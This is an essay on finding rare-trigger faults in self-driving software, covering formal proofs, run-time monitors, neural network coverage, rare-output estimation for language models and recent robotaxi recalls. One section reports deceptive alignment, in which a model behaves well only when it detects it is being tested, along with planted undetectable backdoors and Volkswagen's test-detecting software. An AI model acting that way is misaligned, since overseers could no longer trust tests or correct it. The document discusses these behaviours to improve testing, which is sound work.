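*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) describes RSS as leading to zero accidents if all cars in traffic follow the rules. That guarantee doesn't cover most of the invented car's emergencies, because they arise when somebody else drives badly. Each kind of situation also needs its own rule and proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) reduces the work by splitting a complex scenario into simpler ones and combining their proofs, but someone still has to think of an emergency beside an occupied cycle lane before anyone can prove a rule for it.

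### How large a neural network a solver can handle

A neural network has few branches for an engineer to inspect, but it is a mathematical function, so a verifier can check whether any input in a given range produces a wrong output. Leading tools work through the network layer by layer, calculating bounds on the output for the whole range. If even the worst value within those bounds is acceptable, no input in the range produces a wrong output. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

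Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool in the main track settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
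|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Properties over ranges of five inputs |
| Simplified object detector | Not comparable | It still finds an object in a slightly altered image of 52 by 52 pixels |
| Vision transformers, made shallower for the contest | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to a small image do not change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not change the label |

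A proof about a large neural network can cover only a narrow range of inputs. Most of the competition's image problems concern one picture and small changes to it. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof falls far short of showing that a car recognises every cyclist, a property nobody has formally defined. Even small changes can take a long time to check. When the competition's organisers prepared one benchmark, the winning tool failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

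Proofs about driving over time are harder still. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) say that verification tools can in practice handle only a few hundred neurons, while the planners they study often contain millions. They therefore train a small network to follow paths sampled from the large planner, and verify the small network together with the vehicle's motion. The car can then use the verified paths, although the large planner remains unverified.

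Verification can also find dangerous inputs to a small driving network without anyone having to guess them or wait for them to arise in traffic. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to control a car's speed, then used a solver to find every situation in which the network broke their proved safety condition. The analysis took 3.6 hours and led to 538 examples of crashes in the simulator's default setting.

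### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Nobody can yet prove a whole driving system safe, so it matters how useful a proof about one part is. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certain to fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it might contain no faults, in which case it would never fail. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a simple hard-wired system backed up a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code.

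Their main result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. They can calculate this bound by multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's imperfection is a fixed property of B. Once those probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a particular demand.

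The same multiplication is not valid for two ordinary channels. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, they will usually fail together more often than once in a million demands, because a demand that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other.

Suppose channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for faults that could cause both channels to fail, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. If C is also 1 in 100,000, the claimed failure probability becomes about 2 in 100,000. Reducing the probabilities for A and B to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

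The independence condition must also hold for the assessors' beliefs. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may start to suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby try to include such doubts in C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this dependence as a problem the product bound does not solve.

In the swerve example, the planner is channel A and the emergency routine is channel B. The planner lets an emergency develop once in 10 million miles. If the developers estimate a 1% chance that the routine is imperfect, the bound, ignoring C, is one harmful failure per billion miles. The invented car actually swerves at a cyclist once in 200 million miles, five times as often. The 1% figure means that one in 100 routines built and checked this way would have a fault, and this car has one of the faulty routines. If a solver finds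 that the check is missing, the developers can no longer claim that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would have them replace the whole channel before making that claim again.

A backup can also do harm by acting when it isn't needed. Littlewood and Rushby count that risk separately, because making real emergencies rarer does not reduce it. A false alarm from the estimator could send the hypothetical car into the cycle lane on an otherwise safe road.

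### When the specification leaves out the danger

A solver checks code only against the specification it is given. If the specification is "swerve right when the risk exceeds 0.5", the solver will prove the faulty routine correct, and tests based on that requirement would also pass.

An engineer can use general rules to check whether any calculation might overflow or divide by zero, without knowing what the program is for. Checking requirements about behaviour takes much more work. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports that verifying modules for Scania trucks took considerable effort. For one module, the researchers struggled to write a formal specification because the written requirements were poor and relied on unstated assumptions about how Scania writes its code.

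Littlewood and Rushby describe a February 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one with the better health rating. That computer produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have prevented the emergency, because the underlying mistake was in the requirements for assessing a computer's health.

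Littlewood and Rushby therefore want proofs to cover properties that matter to the safety of the whole system, such as the amount of fuel in each tank, instead of detailed component requirements. For the invented car, "never drive into a space that a cyclist may occupy" is such a property. It applies to any manoeuvre, and a developer could write it without suspecting a problem in the swerve routine.

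### When the road does not match the model

The rule for following another car assumes that the car behind can always brake at 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it would stop in 40 metres. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to the car on ice because its braking assumption would be false.

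Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a simulator. In the written specification for their case study, the "brake" action slowed the car, but in the simulator's configuration it lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up when given the "brake" action, because its new target would be 15. The proof did not apply to that simulator, so they trained a new network with direct control of the brakes.

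A proof about timing can have the same weakness. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the two-channel argument to missed deadlines. Developers measure how long the complex channel takes and use static analysis to calculate an upper limit for the simple one. That analysis relies on a model of the processor, which could be wrong if the processor's manual contains an error. A deadline that is too long for safety would defeat both channels, even if both always met it.

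### Whether the proof covers the released code

Ishii's proof concerns a model of Autoware's controller, so a programming mistake could make the real controller behave differently. Nenchev and colleagues reduce this risk by analysing the code itself. The software that runs could still differ from the code they analysed, because a compiler has to translate that code and developers may change it later.

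Proof has an advantage over road testing when software changes. An update can make millions of test miles much less relevant, but with each release developers can rerun an automatic check that takes minutes and get a result as strong as the old one, provided the assumptions still hold.

Verification tools can have faults too. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or missing a counterexample, compared with one from the winner and none from the runner-up. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

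### Leaving the estimator out of a proof

An engineer can do without the estimator more easily in a proof than in a test, because the proof can let the estimator's output be any number from 0 to 1. If the engineer proves this way that the repaired routine never steers into an occupied lane, the result holds for any estimator with outputs in that range, including one nobody has written yet.

A proof can miss the failure if one of its assumptions excludes the trigger. Suppose the engineer has the solver assume that r never exceeds 0.5, perhaps because it never did in 3 million miles of testing. Under that assumption, the solver will correctly report that the faulty routine never swerves at a cyclist. This has the same flaw as testing with a stub that always reports a low risk, and it repeats the Ariane 5 mistake of treating an expected range as a physical limit.

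The same method applies to inputs from people. In the Waymo incident of 12 January, a remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals. An engineer could have left the assistant's answer open and used the solver to check whether any answer would make the car pass a bus with its stop arm out. This check would not have required an example of an assistant making a mistake.

Engineers have to restrict some inputs in a proof. If the cameras may report anything, a car could fail to detect a cyclist and hit them, so no useful proof is possible. Engineers therefore have to assume, for instance, that the camera detects a cyclist within a certain distance, and then support that assumption with tests.

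### Checking the assumptions while driving

A run-time monitor checks a condition while the system operates. ModelPlex derives this condition from a model that has been proved safe. At each control step, the monitor checks the car's situation and the controller's chosen action against the condition. If they satisfy it, the proof covers that action. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over, for example by braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Prebet and colleagues, 2023) uses ModelPlex monitors with RSS to detect whether a safety proof applies.

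This reply to the objections is strong where the car can check the assumption and still has time to act. In the swerve example, a monitor could require a recent image of an empty lane before allowing any swerve, and otherwise make the car brake. Even if the trigger never appeared in testing, the monitor would stop the car from swerving at a visible cyclist the first time the trigger occurred.

Monitors help with some assumptions more than others. A car that detects ice only when it brakes may already be too close to stop. A monitor that uses the same camera as the planner will also miss a cyclist the camera fails to capture. The fallback needs its own proof too, since braking hard is not always safe.

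A monitor can also find too many violations to be useful. Prebet and colleagues planned to apply one form of protection only when the simulated traffic behaved as their model predicted. The traffic differed so much from the predictions that this rule would have switched the protection off in most situations. They therefore kept only the most safety-critical parts of the check.

Monitoring during road tests also provides evidence about the proof's assumptions. If a reliable monitor records no violation of an assumption, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often violations occur.

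## Learned components, where no line of code marks the trigger

A reviewer or a solver can find the missing lane check because the swerve routine is readable code. If a neural network controls when and where the car swerves, there is no such code. The fault lies somewhere in the network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that training set from examples, and it appears as a wrong response to certain inputs. Verification tools can prove properties of such a network only when it is small or the range of inputs is narrow, so developers depend more on tests.

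### The swerve example as a single network

Suppose the developers of the invented car replace the estimator and the emergency routine with one network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. They train it on recordings of skilled drivers that include many emergency swerves, nearly all with the cycle lane empty. The network learns to swerve right when another car pulls out, but nothing about cyclists alongside. It swerves as rarely as the old routine did, and a cyclist is in the lane for the same share of swerves.

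The mileage calculations still hold, because they depend only on how often the trigger arises. Several cheaper methods stop working.

| Test method | Separate estimator and routine | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Shows that the routine never ran | Shows all the code running on almost any trip |
| Setting the risk to 0.6 by hand | Starts the routine | There is no risk value to set |
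| Looking for a lane check in the log | Exposes the fault in one run | There is no separate check to log |
| Searching simulated traffic | Can find the collision | Can find the collision |
| Repeating a swerve with the lane occupied | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault |

The losses are smaller in end-to-end systems with separate stages that are trained together, because testers can still read and overwrite the values passed between stages.

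In this example the trigger is at least easy to describe. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where it is not. A driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right and hit the guardrail when given a slightly darker version of the same image. A list of driving situations would probably treat the two images as one situation.

### What "present during testing" means for a network

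Presence used to mean that the estimator was in the tested car, switched on and in the release version. In a merged network, engineers cannot leave the estimator out or replace it with a stub, which rules out the kind of omission that hid the Ariane 5 fault. They also lose the convenient shortcut of skipping the camera images and giving a planner the exact positions of other vehicles.

The input images are also part of the condition. A simulator can run the release network with every weight correct and still never produce the trigger, for instance if the trigger is a pattern of glare that the simulator doesn't render. For a learned system, presence should therefore mean that the released weights receive the kind of input the car's sensors will supply.

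Which version was tested also matters more for a learned component. When developers edit the old estimator, the swerve routine stays the same, so earlier tests of the routine still provide some evidence. Retraining the merged network can change every weight at once. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a language model to write more secure code and counted insecure answers at successive training steps. On one task, the rate fell from 7.2 in 1,000 after six steps to 9 in 100,000 after eight, an 80-fold change. That training was meant to reduce the failures, but retraining for another purpose could unintentionally raise a failure rate.

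Developers can still run a regression test without knowing why the network swerves, by comparing how often the old and new versions swerve over the same simulated miles.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues showed that code coverage is a poor measure of how much of a neural network a test exercises. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that each combine several numbers and pass on a result. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

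The testing tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually alters an image, looking for changes that make one network disagree with the others and that activate neurons no test has activated yet. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the images. DeepXplore found thousands of wrong responses in 15 networks, and its inputs reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

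Other researchers soon proposed refinements, such as dividing each neuron's output range into sections and counting how many the tests reach. All of these measures raise the question of whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

An example that Pei and colleagues use to support their method also gives a reason to doubt it. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because neurons for "red" and "nose" are both active. A photograph of a red car would activate the first neuron, and an ordinary face would activate the second. These two tests would cover both neurons without producing the combination that causes the mistake.

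The experiments mostly support the doubt. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the early successes probably came from searching for adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a network) and that the high coverage was incidental. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

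Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images, which are more relevant to accidental triggers. Many images are misclassified for the same reason, so they grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. Across four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults a test set exposed. Test sets with more varied images, measured by the volume that the images' features span, tended to expose more faults. These networks were image classifiers, though, and a driving network also has to respond to its own earlier actions.

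Some later measures lack basic properties of coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure from 2023 that depends on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, its score is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, although adding tests should never reduce coverage. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues are more positive about a measure that ignores neurons and counts combinations of features in the input images, much as combinatorial testing does. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection.

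### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Much recent work on very rare failures in neural networks concerns language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers study these failures because the models are used at large scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

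*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set an early benchmark for estimating how often random inputs of a given kind make a model choose a particular token. Wu and Hilton used three small models and ran more than 4 billion inputs for each model and kind of input to establish the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

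Their first approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. Their second, activation extrapolation, can give an estimate even if no run produces the token. One version runs the model on n inputs, records its internal values just before the output, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records (about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs), and calculates what share of them would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

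Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Activation extrapolation still matters for premise 4, that nothing short of running the trigger would reveal a fault, because it can in principle reveal a failure that no run has produced. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

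*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that searches often return an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake in a safety test. The paper's own method works through the model's internal values in stages, each moderately likely given the one before. For example, nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each would reach a one-in-a-billion event. This method was usually more accurate than recombining records when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate.

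### Forecasting from a small evaluation

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be among far more inputs than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. Each query therefore has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer in the test was harmless. The forecast takes four steps:

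1. Estimate p for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast for the highest score among n queries is −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which researchers also use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent falls by a third each time:

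| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method. But 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

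Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated exactly with little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries and assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source.

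### When the evaluation lacks the rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models, it underestimated the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this can happen when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of input that appears later, because the fitted line then describes only the common kinds.

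Their experiment with a simulated agent is closer to driving. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. An evaluation of 96 grids had about a one in seven chance of including even one such grid, while a deployment of 1,920 grids contained about three. An evaluation of the invented car's merged network would have the same problem if it included no emergency beside an occupied cycle lane.

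Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast, which reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and also improved those results. This kind of training needs a safeguard. In a separate experiment with a language model that had to keep a password secret, training without one improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

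The rare trigger may also be just an unusual choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. One tested model had about a one in a million chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering a rewording with much the same meaning. Testing only the original wording would have given almost no warning of this failure.

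Angell and colleagues measured such small probabilities by shifting the model's internal values to make harmful answers common, then using importance sampling to correct the result. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reichherzer and colleagues made failures common by reversing the effect of safety training, then extrapolated back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled answers per batch, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Those rates were as low as a few in 100,000.

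Both methods can give wrong estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. On one coding task, none of the failing programs that Reichherzer and colleagues had collected from the real model appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate at only 1.3% of its true value, while their extrapolation was 31% too high. On another task, the extrapolated rate was only 12% of the true one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and spends more of the budget on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

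### Software that behaves differently under test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had run and air pressure among the clues the software used. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

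The trigger in this case was ordinary driving, so it was rare only in the laboratory. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary drive could have exposed the software, but repeating the standard test a million times would not have. Under the rule of three, a million clean tests bound the failure rate only under test conditions. After the discovery, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

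Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but a learned system could acquire similar behaviour without anyone writing it. A driving network might respond to some feature of simulated images that real ones lack, and so drive better in the simulator than on the road. Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model checks its inputs for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing such a model on inputs drawn from a distribution wide enough that any input it might meet in use has at least a tiny chance of appearing. Developers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that distribution, even if no test produced one. This is still a proposal, and Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens from very small models.

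Making tests harder to recognise helps even if the system still recognises most of them. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 miles of ordinary driving but never when it detects a test. If it detects the test in 99% of test miles, it fails once in 100,000 test miles, and 300,000 test miles give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it always detects the test, no amount of test mileage will reveal the failure. Developers can also compare failure rates in tests and in ordinary use. A large gap would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that the tests were too easy.

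### Planted and accidental triggers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can give a model a trigger that nobody can find by examining the model's behaviour.

That result does not carry over to accidental triggers. An attacker can choose a trigger that never arises in traffic until the attacker presents it, so a failure-free test record puts no limit on how often the attacker could cause a failure. An accidental trigger harms people only as often as it arises on the road. Enough test miles in similar conditions will therefore probably include it, even though nobody can identify the weights responsible.

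Searches also remain useful for finding accidental triggers, because nobody designed those triggers to be hard to find. DeepXplore started from ordinary images and took about one second on average to find each wrong response on a laptop. Like any search, though, it could explore only the features it was set to vary.

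## What robotaxi recalls show about where such failures are found

Developers of self-driving cars publish little about the faults they catch before release, but they have to disclose some of the ones they miss. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles already on the road must send NHTSA a description of the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. The remedy for driverless cars is usually new software, so a recall need not take them off the road. The reports on Waymo's 2026 recalls, and on earlier ones by Tesla and Cruise, describe faults that the developers' tests missed and how each one was found.

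### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-based limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

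The software recognised the water, so the fault was in its response, as in the swerve example. A tester could have checked the response without any water by writing "flooded lane ahead" into the perception output at various speeds and seeing whether the car stopped. Waymo's report does not mention such a test or explain why the software only slowed the car. The right rule may have been hard to write, because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous and most puddles are harmless.

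This failure may have been about as rare as the invented car's swerve at a cyclist. Waymo (2026) put its driverless mileage at more than 220 million by the end of March, and the recall report cites only one event. But one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and miles driven on dry roads don't show how a car handles a flood.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo let employees ride in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways from early 2024 and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. At least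 one had a passenger, whom The Washington Times (2026) interviewed.

Waymo said the software in the Bay Area events had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. Tests that check one hazard at a time can miss the second kind of fault, because the car may avoid an obstacle in one test and stay out of a coned lane in another, yet choose wrongly when it has to do both.

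The 13 events happened on only three days. Every car that takes a road during a closure encounters the same cones, so a fleet can go weeks without a failure and then have several in one night. As in the hypothetical ice storm, the fleet has far fewer separate chances to find the fault than its mileage suggests.

Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Cars entered closed freeway lanes again in eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three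 days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no permanent remedy yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

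The autumn incidents show that the June software did not solve the whole problem, but we can't tell how much it helped without knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it. The incidents also show that the failure was not especially rare. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in those 40 days, with one known incident per 2 million miles. That is five times as often as the swerve trigger arises, and the rate per freeway mile must be even higher.

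### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The recall also appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan argues that driving is largely social behaviour and that developers will have to solve endless situations of this kind one by one. That seems too pessimistic about this collision. Its trigger combines an officer directing traffic with an obstructed view, and a tester who listed both conditions for combinatorial testing would have tested them together.

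The rolling roadblock supports Hogan better. In this manoeuvre, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of it before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. A tester who had never heard of it could easily leave it off the list.

### Two earlier recalls

Tesla's recall of October 2021 involved a new test version of its driver-assistance software, which it had sent to a limited group of owners. In some of their cars, two chips in the on-board computer stopped communicating, and the neural networks that process camera video ran irregularly. The software then miscalculated the velocities of nearby vehicles, which set off false collision warnings and sometimes emergency braking. The same fault could make the invented car swerve on a clear road. Testing the software on an ordinary workstation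 would probably have missed the fault, because the trigger depended on the car's hardware.

Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had a fault in software that runs only after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software mistook the crash for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. It drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath.

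Cruise estimated in its recall report that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, so by that estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 39%. Testers could have started the pull-over routine at will by simulating collisions, but they would have found this fault only if some simulations left a person under the car.

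| Recall | Trigger | Part at fault | How it came to light | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | Two chips lose communication | Velocity estimates | Owners' reports within about a day | 11,704 | Return to the old version, then corrected software |
| Cruise, 2023 | A person under the car after a crash | Judgement of the impact, and the pull-over routine | A crash with a serious injury | 950 | The car stays put after such a crash |
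| Waymo, flooded roads | Deep water on a faster road | Response to detected water | One empty car drove into a flood | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent remedy in development in May |
| Waymo, construction zones | Cones or closure signs, sometimes with another hazard | Recognition of the zone, and ranking of hazards | 13 entries on three days | 3,871 | New software |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Closed freeway lanes | Recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | 11 entries in 40 days | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now |
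| Waymo, hand signals | An officer briefly hidden from view | Response to hand signals | A collision | 4,488 | New software |

Testers could have thought of most of these triggers in advance, since floods, cones and police officers appear in handbooks for learner drivers, although any of these tests is easy to propose once the failure is known. The recalls therefore only weakly support premise 3, that testers cannot produce a trigger they do not know about. They fit better with the explanation that tests included the hazard but not the right speed, combination or pass mark.

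### What recalls leave out

All six faults came to light on public roads, but that follows from how recalls arise. If a simulation exposes a fault before release, the developer repairs it and no recall follows. The share of faults that testing catches is

share caught = C / (C + E)

where C is the number caught before release and E is the number that escape. Recalls provide no information about C. Six escaped faults would mean that testing caught 50% if developers had caught six others, and 99% if they had caught 594. The cases prove that some faults escape, and nothing more about the share.

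Recalls also undercount E. They omit faults whose triggers have not yet arisen, failures nobody noticed, and problems the manufacturer did not consider safety defects. The invented car could swerve into an empty cycle lane many times without a recall. Recalls therefore probably over-represent faults that occur fairly often or cause obvious harm, and they will mostly miss faults with the rarest triggers.

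Developers' internal fault records could show what share of faults testing catches. Each record would need to include the release that introduced the fault, what exposed it (a component test, simulation, track test or event on the road) and how often its trigger occurs in real driving. The trigger rate is essential because a developer might catch 99% of faults triggered once every 10,000 miles but only 20% of those triggered once every 10 million. Developers would also need to revise the figures for each release for years, as they discovered dormant faults.

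A quicker method is to plant faults with known trigger rates in a copy of the software and count how many the testers find. If they find 30 out of 40, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. The estimate applies to real faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. The planted faults may well be easier to find, because someone had to think of them first.

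Two teams can also estimate how many faults a release contains by testing it independently. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain undetected. But this method assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Faults with rare triggers can be hard for both teams to find, which breaks that assumption, so the estimate will tend to be too low for them.

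### Finding faults in operation

Developers can look for faults after a version leaves the test site in several ways, including a staged release. They install the version on a few cars first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Tesla released a version to a small part of its fleet in 2021, and a fault that appeared in many of those cars within a day never reached the others.

Staged release works less well for rare triggers. Suppose the invented car's developer has a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and installs the swerve routine on 5% of it for two weeks. Those cars drive 400,000 miles, which gives a 4% chance of meeting the trigger. The first stage will almost certainly show no failure, and the developer will then install the routine on the whole fleet.

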